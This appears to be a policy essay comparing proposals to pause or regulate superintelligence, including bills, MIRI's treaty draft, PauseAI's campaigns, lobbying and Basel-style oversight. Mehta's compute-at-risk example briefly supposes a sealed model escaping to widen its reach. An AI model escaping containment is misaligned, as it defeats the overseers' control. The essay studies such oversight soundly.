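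In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK. ControlAI drafted the bill, and bills from individual members very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. They also wanted him to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government declined to support the bill.

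Alfour seems to be right that many legislators will talk about extinction if someone tells them about it. They did so without a mass movement behind them, unlike the imaginary member of the European Parliament. But a legislator risks little by signing, and ControlAI has not yet persuaded the government to do something politically risky. Da Rui and Fournes would say that the government needs to hear from voters. The government may also think the ban is bad policy. Voters would then have to overcome that disagreement, which is harder than making it safer for a politician who already agrees to act.

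### What a pause would contain

MIRI's technical governance team published a detailed draft of a pause treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops work toward superintelligence but lets people keep using existing AI. The draft has three main parts:

- Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and monitor runs above 10²². Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 20 times the banned level.
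- They would track advanced AI chips and require owners to keep all but small clusters in declared facilities, where inspectors could check their use. The cutoff is the equivalent of 16 H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.
- They would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

The research ban addresses a problem Elmore also raised. If a treaty limited only computing power, researchers could keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Members might stay within the limit and still build something dangerous, or capability could jump suddenly when the limit ended. Elmore suggested raising the limit gradually on a schedule, or controlling chip production more tightly. MIRI's answer is more thorough but more intrusive, because governments would have to police what scientists study as well as what companies build.

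In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

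The bill defines superintelligence partly as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. This definition describes the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but a developer may not know whether a model meets it until after training. MIRI's limit is easier to check in advance, but it has the weakness Leicht found in the EU's threshold, because developers can improve models in ways it does not measure. A US law also would not bind Chinese developers, and da Rui and Fournes themselves say that a unilateral pause is not a long-term solution.

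Supporters of a pause think smaller rules cannot replace one. Reporting and auditing laws may reveal a danger, but they do not by themselves stop a company from continuing. MIRI believes nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so an inspector would have no adequate safety standard to apply. If a single mistake could be fatal, regulators could not learn from accidents as they did with cars and aircraft. This argument is strong if MIRI is right about the technical problem. Someone who expects warning signs and time to respond has much more reason to start with audits.

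Some supporters also doubt that modest proposals are easier to pass. They cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required the largest developers to write safety plans and undergo audits. Several developers opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. However, both houses of the legislature had passed the bill, so the veto does not show that companies can block every moderate rule. Asking for a pause might still make such rules look reasonable by comparison, as Elmore hoped.

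### What the companies have said

Some developers say they would like to be able to slow down. Da Rui and Fournes quote a public statement in which Anthropic favored "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development." A blog post, Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026), quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying he would support a pause "if there was international collaboration."

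In *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, the announcement for its February march, PauseAI UK asked the chief executive of every AI company to say they would support a pause if every other company and country paused at the same time and independent auditors checked that they had.

The auditors are an important part of this demand. If every company would rather pause together than race, and would not cheat, each only needs to know that the others feel the same way, and public statements could provide that assurance. But if each would secretly keep going while the others stopped, their statements would mean little without inspections. Interviews can't show which is true, because a company that planned to cheat would also say it supported a pause.

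Executives have also asked governments to do more. Cappelletti reports that President Trump's resistance to greater oversight has put him at odds with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk. Several employees of AI companies made a more specific demand by endorsing the Sanders-Casar bill, which would halt their companies' most advanced work. They include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer.

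A company that supports a pause only if everyone joins gives up nothing until governments reach an agreement. But its statement of support still helps campaigners, who can tell hesitant legislators that even industry leaders see a case for slowing down.

### Does public opinion matter here?

Skeptics doubt that winning over the public is worth the effort, because a few heads of government and company executives would decide whether to pause. Da Rui and Fournes agree that unorganized concern has almost no influence. But they warn that industry lobbyists can quietly dissuade even a politician who privately supports a pause, unless organized voters are watching.

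Da Rui and Fournes also acknowledge that countries agreed on past moratoriums, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. They reply that companies and governments have much stronger reasons to continue with AI. This is plausible, since no large industry depended on cloning people. But an AI movement would have to be very powerful to overcome those incentives.

PauseAI may have had some influence. In 2025, its UK chapter organized an open letter to Hassabis about Google DeepMind's safety commitments, and 60 policymakers signed. Google had not given the UK AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but it did for Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter. The letter may have helped, though the timing alone doesn't show that. If it did, Google was responding to policymakers at least as much as to the public.

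PauseAI also held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, which eight MEPs attended. Da Rui and Fournes say the conference led Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, to suggest extending the EU's code of practice toward conditional limits on development. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes his proposal as extending the code to models that companies use internally. Either change would matter if the EU adopted it, and officials could work out the details without much public attention.

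### Keeping a movement on course

Leicht expects people with more common grievances to take over any AI safety movement. PauseAI's own members also see this risk. In another comment on the strategy post, a director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The Australian chapter tries to bring every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction.

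PauseAI relies on its structure for protection. Every national chapter adopts the same mission, public positions and code of conduct, and makes most other decisions itself. The global organization can take away a chapter's right to use the name, and it is gaining control of the chapters' web domains and social media accounts. PauseAI considers it a warning sign if supporters start describing themselves as opponents of technology. It refuses to work with anyone who advocates violence, and it always asks for an international treaty so that it doesn't seem to want the West to stop alone.

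These rules may keep PauseAI on message, but it cannot impose them on its partners. It organized the February march with groups that focus on present harms. In Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Fournes tells the crowd that its members have different concerns, including labor, art and democracy, but have all concluded that AI should slow down. Da Rui and Fournes add that, at a meeting after the march, people who had come because of present harms came to support a pause. On December 5, however, one partner, Pull the Plug, marched again with the environmental group Extinction Rebellion. According to Mills, they demanded state controls on AI and on the growth of data centers.

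The American coalition is broader still. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called for a walkout on October 20, with partners that included a nurses' union, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. The coalition can reach far more people than PauseAI can alone, but it makes PauseAI's goal of appealing across party lines harder to achieve because several partners are closely associated with the left.

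PauseAI does not fully control even its name, because PauseAI US has its own leadership. One commenter complained that Elmore's personal attacks on people in AI safety made it hard to work with PauseAI US, and that they also damaged PauseAI because the groups share a name. A member of her staff replied that it is right to confront people who join AI companies they believe may destroy humanity. The exchange gives some support to Leicht's fear that campaigners will make insiders' work harder, though the main complaint was about how campaigners treat insiders, not about lost access to officials.

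Da Rui and Fournes argue that concern about AI is rising whether or not anyone organizes it, and that without a disciplined movement people will express it in more hostile ways. If that is right, safety advocates cannot prevent drift by staying away. They would still need enough members and money to influence a much larger crowd that mostly joined for other reasons.

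## Who gets their way when few people are watching

Supporters of quiet governance expect experts to have more influence over AI rules when few voters are following the issue. Pepper Culpepper's research suggests that companies would gain even more. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he argues that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

### Culpepper's theory

Culpepper studied the rules for hostile takeovers, in which someone buys a company against the wishes of its managers. Managers care intensely about these rules because a new owner may fire them, while most voters have no opinion. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan ended up with rules that ranged from permissive to restrictive. According to *Quiet politics*, a review of the book, Culpepper found that neither the party in power nor the coalition of interest groups explained the differences. In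 all four countries, the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often despite substantial political opposition.

He thinks managers win through expertise, lobbying and deference. A minister who wants to change takeover law needs advice from people who understand it, and many of them work for large companies. A legislator who wanted to challenge that advice would have to spend months learning the subject and would win few votes for doing so. Reporters have little reason to learn it for a story that hardly anyone will read. Legislators and reporters therefore tend to accept what managers tell them. If voters start to care, learning the subject becomes worthwhile and managers lose much of their advantage.

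Managers also sit on the committees that write the rules. In 1997, the Dutch Peters Committee, chaired by a former chief executive, wrote a voluntary code on how companies should be run. Listed companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange had seats on the committee, but unions did not. Companies essentially ignored the code's 40 recommendations, and scholars of corporate finance treat it as a textbook failure of self-regulation. Culpepper points out that this outcome suited managers well because they kept their takeover defenses.

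The book also separates formal rules, such as laws and regulations, from informal ones, such as voluntary codes. Combined with salience, this gives four kinds of rule-making:

| | Formal rules | Informal rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Low salience** | Bureaucratic network negotiation: officials settle the details with firms and other specialists | Private interest governance: firms largely write their own rules |
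| **High salience** | Partisan contestation: parties compete for votes over the issue | Social partner bargaining: employers and unions negotiate in public view |

Most quiet AI governance belongs in the top row. Chip export controls are formal, while technical standards and voluntary testing are mostly informal. Companies probably have the most freedom to shape the informal rules, since no legislature or agency has to approve them.

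Managers in the four countries wanted different things and got different rules, which is good evidence that their preferences mattered. But these cases drew little public attention, so they can't show by themselves what more attention would have changed. Executive pay is a better test because voters' interest in it rose. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) describes how this happened in Switzerland. The airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, and the public learned how much its managers had earned. Campaigners launched an initiative against "fat-cat salaries" in 2006, and in 2013 nearly 68% of voters approved it despite opposition from business.

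### Where business loses

The political scientist Mark Smith examined more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a leading business lobby, took a position. *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*, an article in American Affairs, summarizes his finding that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Business can be weaker when it is united, because an issue that matters to every kind of company usually matters to many voters too, which gives politicians a reason to resist. By this logic, a handful of frontier developers could weaken a rule on model testing more easily than all of American business could defeat a popular tax.

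American Affairs also describes a study by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues of nearly 100 randomly chosen lobbying fights, which found almost no relationship between money and policy change. One reason is that American institutions make any change difficult, which favors whoever likes the law as it is. A developer that wants no new federal duties only has to prevent a bill from passing. But when the industry wanted Congress to block state AI laws, it needed to pass a bill, and the Senate rejected the idea almost unanimously. Leicht notes that the opponents ranged from artists in Nashville to people worried about AI doom, who agreed on little besides opposing the proposal.

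In a newer book, *Billionaire Backlash*, Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that corporate scandals can make an obscure issue prominent enough for business to lose. Lee says in an interview (Grossmann 2026, *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*) that they surveyed nearly 70,000 people over almost a decade. In experiments in six countries, some respondents read published news about a real scandal and others did not. Those who read it became more supportive of regulating companies, quite consistently across countries and industries. Lee had expected stories about individual victims to be more powerful, but they mostly worked no better than a plain account of what the company had done.

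A scandal reduces a complicated subject to a simple one, and it shows angry people that many others are angry too. In 2010, a Senate subcommittee under Carl Levin published emails in which Goldman Sachs employees disparaged an investment they were selling to clients. Republicans had been blocking the Dodd-Frank financial regulation bill. Culpepper says they still opposed it, but they stopped blocking it within days because they didn't want to defend Goldman on television. Eight years later, a new law exempted more banks from some of Dodd-Frank's requirements.

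Public anger isn't enough to produce a law, so Culpepper and Lee stress the role of people who have a proposal ready and keep pushing it. In Gultasli's interview, *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*, Culpepper gives the example of a California property developer who wanted stronger privacy rules. In 2018, the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had taken the data of nearly 90 million Facebook users. The developer pushed for a referendum, and technology companies agreed to a law to avoid it. When later amendments threatened to weaken that law, he won a referendum in 2020 that included protections against such changes.

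This is encouraging for advocates of mobilization, but Culpepper calls scandals "temporary punctuations within a broader equilibrium of business dominance." Scandals also have less effect on issues that already divide the parties. Revelations about ExxonMobil moved Democrats and Republicans differently because climate change was already partisan. A future AI scandal might be similarly limited in its effect if campaigns had made AI safety one party's cause.

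### Companies can use attention too

The people fighting over an issue partly determine how salient it becomes. Morgan and Ibsen report that in March 2014 only 13% of British adults listed Europe among their top three concerns for the next election, yet within a few years Brexit dominated British politics. Companies can also raise an issue's salience. German banks won looser capital rules by persuading other businesses and unions that credit for smaller firms was at stake. Swiss business groups warned that a higher inheritance tax would drive away investment, and voters soundly rejected the increase. Similar warnings failed in the Brexit referendum, where opponents dismissed them as "Project Fear."

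In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) accepts that companies have learned to fight in public and that large firms increasingly act alone instead of through associations. He still thinks quiet politics is "alive and well," though it also benefits groups other than business. Danish unions, for instance, have done well from deals made out of public view.

Companies may not need to lobby. Governments depend on them for investment and jobs, and so may avoid rules that could drive them away. Political scientists call this structural power. A president who believes that American security depends on leading in AI has a reason to go easy on developers even if they don't lobby. In that case, light regulation would not be evidence that companies had lobbied successfully out of public view, and drawing more public attention to AI might not change the outcome.

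Culpepper notes that expert committees tend to favor business without much challenge, except where businesses disagree with each other. Frontier developers disagree about regulation, so his theory gives a less definite prediction for AI than it did for takeovers.

### What the industry has spent

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 people who lobbied the US government on AI at least once in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Many work for several clients. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairings between a lobbyist and a client, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other clients for 18%.

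These figures overstate the frontier developers' advantage. The count includes lobbyists who worked on data centers or self-driving vehicles, and lobbyists who handle many subjects besides AI. Most of the corporate clients were outside the software industry, and a hospital group's lobbyists may have no interest in how developers test models. But few of these lobbyists were likely asking for stricter safety rules.

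Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). The watchdog Project On Government Oversight found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

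AI companies do not all lobby for the same rules. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Anthropic's lobbying included export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The company supports some rules that others oppose.

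### Money in the 2026 elections

Election spending shows the same split. Leading the Future, the network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Leading the Future received $125 million, while Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

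The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's law on frontier developers, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry may have helped defeat an opponent without gaining an ally. Bores argued in an interview with The Intercept that all this money had made AI a more prominent issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

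After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers he interviewed thought the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

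Super PACs can hide such losses by also backing candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI groups took as a model. A spokesman advertised a success rate of about 92%. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

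These results fit Culpepper's theory, since the industry did poorly once voters cared. But they are weak evidence about quiet politics, because elections are so public. The advertisements are more revealing. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. One group funded by Leading the Future praised a Utah Democrat for fighting MAGA, and another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior." Public First's groups used the same tactic. With such advertisements, a group can reward a politician for a position on AI without telling voters that AI is the reason. Legislators know who paid, so the threat of spending may influence them even on rules that voters don't follow.

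### A quiet change to the AI Act

An early dispute over the EU's AI Act is closer to the kind of contest Culpepper studied. In September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its general-purpose model at the time, was not by itself a high-risk system. A high-risk label would have brought strict requirements, including human oversight. Billy Perrigo, who obtained the paper for TIME through freedom of information requests, reported in June 2023 that earlier drafts of the Act had suggested treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, but the text the European Parliament had just approved did not. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to lighten the burden on large AI providers.

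The companies made their requests when few voters were watching, and they got much of what they asked for. However, they may have persuaded officials on the merits. A general-purpose model can help write either a poem or a medical diagnosis, so regulating it by use is reasonable. After ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, Parliament added separate duties for the makers of such models, and the final Act of 2024 kept a version of them. Public attention may have led to these duties, but the models also became much more capable in those months, which gave experts new reasons to want rules.

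### Does AI have a stronger expert side?

Leicht rejects the comparison with older fights in which "scrappy NGOs" faced the tobacco industry. He says good ideas for AI policy come from a well-funded group of organizations, and that reasonable policymakers are listening. Supporters of regulation have less money than the industry, but he thinks they make up for it with their position in Washington and the prospect that voters will care more later.

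Public First outspent its rival by nearly two to one in the New York primary, which supports his point about money. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, was plainly exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." But much of the money for regulation comes from Anthropic, which is itself a frontier developer. That money may help experts defend rules that Anthropic can accept, such as safety reporting, but it is less likely to help them with rules that every developer opposes, which may include the strictest safety rules.

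Leicht's point about future voters also partly supports Culpepper's argument. If companies compromise because they expect the public to become angry, then the prospect of salience already limits their power.

To decide between them, researchers would need to compare drafts of little-watched AI rules with the final versions, and record what developers and independent experts had asked for. The informative cases are those where the two groups disagreed, so a developer's overall success rate can mislead. In a hypothetical case, developers ask for 40 changes and get 30, which looks like capture. But if independent experts supported 25 of those 30 and opposed the remaining 15 of the 40 requests, developers won only 5 of the 15 disagreements.

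Culpepper's theory predicts that developers would win most disputes in which they were united, but would do worse on similar rules when voters were paying attention. For Leicht's reply to hold, experts would have to win a good share of disputes even when developers were united and the public wasn't paying attention. To test these claims, researchers would have to choose rules at random, because the best-known cases are the ones that attracted attention. They would also have to check what companies did afterward, since experts could win every argument over the wording of a voluntary code and companies could still largely ignore it, as they did the Peters Committee's recommendations.

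## How bank regulators made global rules without a treaty

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is the best-known example of quiet governance across borders. It is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that writes safety standards for international banks. No treaty created it and few voters have heard of it, yet most countries with international banks have adopted its rules. If AI regulators could set international rules in the same way, they might not need the binding treaty that PauseAI wants.

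### A committee without legal power

By 1974, one country's supervisors could no longer contain the failure of even a medium-sized bank. That June, German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, which traded heavily in foreign currencies. It was afternoon in Germany but still morning in New York, so some banks had already paid Herstatt in marks and were waiting for the dollars it owed them. Citéco's *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany* describes how lending between banks in New York came to a standstill, which almost brought down other institutions.

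Central bank governors from the Group of Ten, a club of wealthy countries, set up the Committee at the end of that year. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) hosts it in Basel, Switzerland. The Committee has since grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, according to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. It first worked out which country should supervise a bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries, so that none escaped supervision. In the 1980s it turned to capital, which absorbs a bank's losses.

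The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force, according to its *Charter*. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, an academic chapter, adds that the charter is not a treaty and the Committee has no legal personality. Senior officials decide by consensus. They publish a draft standard, normally take comments for 90 days, and then agree on a final text, which each member promises to adopt through its own country's rule-making process by a set date.

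In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies can change most capital rules without a vote in Congress, while the EU usually has to pass legislation. According to the BIS, political responsibility for financial rules stays with domestic policymakers.

The Committee did not need legal powers because its members already had them. A bank needs a license, and its supervisor can order it to raise capital, stop it from paying dividends, or close it.

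### The 1988 capital rule

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. It comes mainly from shareholders and past profits, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), now known as Basel I, set this minimum:

capital ≥ 0.08 × Σᵢ wᵢAᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the amount of asset i and wᵢ is its risk weight, which ranges from 0% for the debt of wealthy governments to 100% for ordinary company loans.

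Suppose a bank has lent $100 to companies and $100 to home buyers. Company loans have a weight of 100%. Mortgages have a weight of 50%, because in most countries they had rarely led to losses. The weighted total is $100 + $50 = $150, and the bank needs capital equal to 8% of that, or $12. At least half of the $12 must be core capital, meaning shareholders' money and disclosed reserves. If the bank replaces its company loans with US government bonds, which have a weight of 0%, the weighted total falls to $50 and the bank needs only $4, though it is as large as before.

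The Committee acknowledged that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements." A loan to a struggling company required no more capital than a loan to a very safe one. But supervisors in every member country could make the same calculation and compare results. Banks had until the end of 1992 to comply, and in 1993 the Committee confirmed that the Group of Ten's main international banks had done so. According to the BIS, almost every country with active international banks eventually adopted the framework.

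### Why countries followed it

Access to foreign markets was a strong reason to comply. In January 1987, American and British regulators agreed on a common capital standard. Banks from other countries wanted to do business in New York and London, and their governments understood that this could be harder for banks that fell short of the standard. Investors and rating agencies also came to treat 8% as a sign of a sound bank, so a bank below it could expect to pay more to borrow even if its own government was lenient.

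Peer review has added some pressure since 2012, when the Committee began checking whether members' rules match its standards. Many members brought their rules closer to the standards during these reviews, but reviewers can do little more than embarrass a government. In 2014, they graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant," the second-lowest of four grades, but the EU kept several of the exceptions they had criticized.

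The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 governments, uses similar methods. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from 24 countries and the EU, and international bodies such as the Basel Committee. It is not based on a treaty either. Members agree to two kinds of review. A thematic review compares how all of them handle one subject, such as bankers' pay. A country review examines a single member, usually to see whether it has fixed problems that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank found earlier. The Board publishes the results and reports to G20 leaders on which members have carried out the agreed reforms.

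This kind of pressure works best on officials who share the goal and care what their foreign colleagues think. A finance ministry that wants stricter rules can cite a bad review in arguments at home, but a government that has decided it wants looser rules can ignore it.

### Congress and the debt crisis

Political scientists disagree about how quietly the 1988 accord came about. Ethan Kapstein, in a 1989 article, explained it as the solution to a problem that all regulators shared. Requiring banks to hold more capital makes them safer but raises their costs, so they may lose business to foreign banks with looser rules. If all countries tighten their rules together, each gets safer banks without that disadvantage. After several Latin American countries ran into debt trouble in 1982, supervisors increasingly agreed that banks had too little capital. In Kapstein's account, this shared view,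 together with leadership from the United States and Britain, made a deal possible.

In 1998, Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors traced the accord to the US Congress. Large American banks had lent heavily to Latin America, and the Reagan administration asked Congress for $8.4 billion more for the IMF to deal with the region's debt crisis. Many voters saw this as a bailout of the banks. Congress approved the money in 1983, but in the same law told regulators to set minimum capital levels and to encourage other governments to strengthen their own banks' capital.

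American banks objected that stricter rules at home would help their Japanese competitors, which held much less capital. An international standard let legislators satisfy angry voters while making Japanese banks bear part of the cost. Oatley and Nabors call this redistributive cooperation, an agreement that leaves some participants worse off than they were without it.

The accord has features that fit both accounts. The Committee gave two aims for it, a sounder banking system and less unequal competition. It also let banks count 45% of their unrealized gains on shares as supplementary capital. This concession was especially valuable to Japanese banks, many of which still owned shares they had bought long before at low prices. It looks like the result of hard bargaining over who would bear the costs, though countries can bargain this way even when they all expect to gain.

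Kapstein also recognized American and British power, so the accounts differ mainly about what prompted the regulators to act. The Committee was independently worried about falling capital. But the 1983 law preceded the negotiations over a common ratio and required American officials to seek foreign cooperation, which is good evidence that Congress mattered.

Basel is only a partial precedent for quiet governance. Experts wrote the rule while few voters were watching, but public anger about a bailout had already reached Congress. Basel isn't a precedent for PauseAI's strategy, because legislators responded to that anger without an organized mass movement.

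### Large banks and Basel II

In 2004 the Committee released Basel II, a replacement for the 1988 rule that was meant to match capital more closely to risk. If their supervisors approved the method, large banks could now estimate how likely each borrower was to default and put the estimates into the Committee's formulas. Suppose a bank's estimates reduce the average weight on the $100 of company loans in the earlier example to 50%. Because the bank has judged its own loans to be fairly safe, its weighted total falls from $150 to $100 and its required capital falls by a third, from $12 to $8.

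Ranjit Lall argued in a 2012 article that large international banks had captured the process. Their association, the Institute of International Finance, reached the Committee early and pressed it to accept banks' own risk models. Smaller banks and other groups joined after the Committee had settled many of the important questions. When American regulators tested the new rules on 26 institutions in 2005, total required capital fell by about 15%, though the Committee had meant to keep it roughly the same.

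Kevin Young was more skeptical about capture. In an article published the same year, he found that banks lobbying the Committee had extensive access but mixed success. The Committee refused one of their most ambitious requests, to let banks set their capital using their own models of a whole loan portfolio. It had also resisted banks in 1988. In a note on that year's consultation, it said it had accepted some comments but rejected others that would have weakened the emphasis on high-quality capital.

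Both can be right, because banks could lose many arguments about details and still win the most valuable one, over whether they could use their own estimates at all. Regulators also had their own reasons to like these estimates, which seemed likely to be more accurate than five fixed weights. The drop in required capital shows that large banks benefited, but it does not by itself show that lobbying caused the drop.

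The Committee later found what BIS calls "a worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated their weighted assets. In 2017, as part of the Basel III reforms, it decided that a bank's own models could not bring its weighted total below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give $150, as in the example, the floor is $108.75, and the bank needs $8.70 of capital instead of $8. The Committee could correct its mistake without a treaty amendment, but it did so only after 13 years and a global financial crisis.

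### The campaign against the American rule

In July 2023, American regulators proposed a rule to put the 2017 standards into effect. They estimated that it would raise capital requirements for the large banks it covered by about 16%. Two Federal Reserve governors, including Michelle Bowman, voted against the proposal. The banks fought it in public. Their trade groups bought television advertisements, some during football games, warning that ordinary people would pay more for loans. Some housing and civil rights groups also objected to how the rule treated mortgages.

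In September 2024, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a version of the 2023 plan that would raise capital requirements for the largest banks by about half as much, but the agencies never issued it. Bowman took over the post after President Trump returned to office. On March 19, 2026, the agencies issued three new proposals, which Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026) summarizes. They also withdrew the 2023 plan, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026).

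The main asset threshold for the new requirements rose from $100 billion to $700 billion, so the full set would reach far fewer banks (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). In *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* (2026), Bowman defended the changes partly as a way to remove overlapping requirements. Large banks were still asking for further adjustments as the comment period closed in June, according to Reuters' *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026).

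The March plan would cut banks' capital requirements by about 5%, while the earlier version could have raised them by up to 20%, according to CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026). Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Bowman told Congress on December 1 she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rule by the end of the year.

The advertisements probably helped the banks, but the 2024 election and the disagreement inside the Federal Reserve make it hard to say how much. Like the German banks that warned about credit for smaller firms, the American banks chose to draw attention to a technical rule. AI developers could try the same with an expensive safety rule.

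The delay also shows the weakness of an agreement that nobody can enforce. American officials helped write the 2017 standards, but nine years later the United States had not fully adopted them. The EU and Britain then postponed parts of their versions, partly because they did not want their banks to face stricter rules than American banks did. This is Kapstein's problem again, because a common standard removes the disadvantage of being strict only as long as the important countries follow it.

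### Copying the model for AI

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes the closest adaptation of Basel to AI. The proposal covers models that developers use inside their own companies, which most product rules don't reach. Developers would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government office, and riskier models would automatically face tighter controls. The main measure, effective compute-at-risk, takes the place of a bank's risk-weighted assets:

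ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective amount of computation used in training. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it could affect. A and R both run from zero to one, where one is the level of the most autonomous or most widely used system so far.

Suppose two models each used 10²⁶ operations in training and have an autonomy score of 0.8. The first has a reach of 0.5 and scores 4 × 10²⁵. The second runs in a sealed test environment with a reach of 0.01 and scores 8 × 10²³, 50 times lower. But its score could rise quickly if its developer connected it to other systems or if it escaped. Mehta would therefore recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed, and set a minimum reach value for very capable models.

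A second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, and gives more weight to independent testers and deeper access. An independent tester's 100 hours with full access to a model's internals count as 100, while 100 hours with only the public interface count as 20. A third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A high score on the first measure or a low score on the third would mean more isolation, slower deployment and more audits. Models with little testing would also face tighter controls.

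Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders and says that no US agency has a mandate to require these reports. The system would start as a voluntary pilot and later need a statute. Basel's founders, by contrast, could already give orders to their banks. A committee of AI regulators could coordinate its members' existing powers but couldn't give them new ones.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests an international body that would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. It compares this body to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Only the task force works much like the Basel Committee, since the other two rest on treaties. But the task force has a stronger sanction,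 because it publishes a list of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere wary of doing business there.

Robert Trager, one of the co-authors, led another 2023 proposal that would make loss of market access an explicit penalty. An international organization would certify each country's AI regulation, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. This might work on a country that depends on exports, but it would do less to stop a government that wanted advanced AI for its own military, or a developer that used its best models only internally.

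### Where the comparison fails

AI regulators have no agreed measure like capital. They can count the computation used in training, but it is at best a rough guide to danger, and nobody has a record of AI losses as long as the one banks have for mortgages. Capital also covers losses dollar for dollar, whatever their cause, so it helps even when a bank's risk estimates are wrong. Testing can't absorb damage this way. Even if regulators agreed on every number in Mehta's first formula, they would still have to decide how much testing or isolation makes a given score acceptable, and they have no equivalent of the 8% capital requirement.

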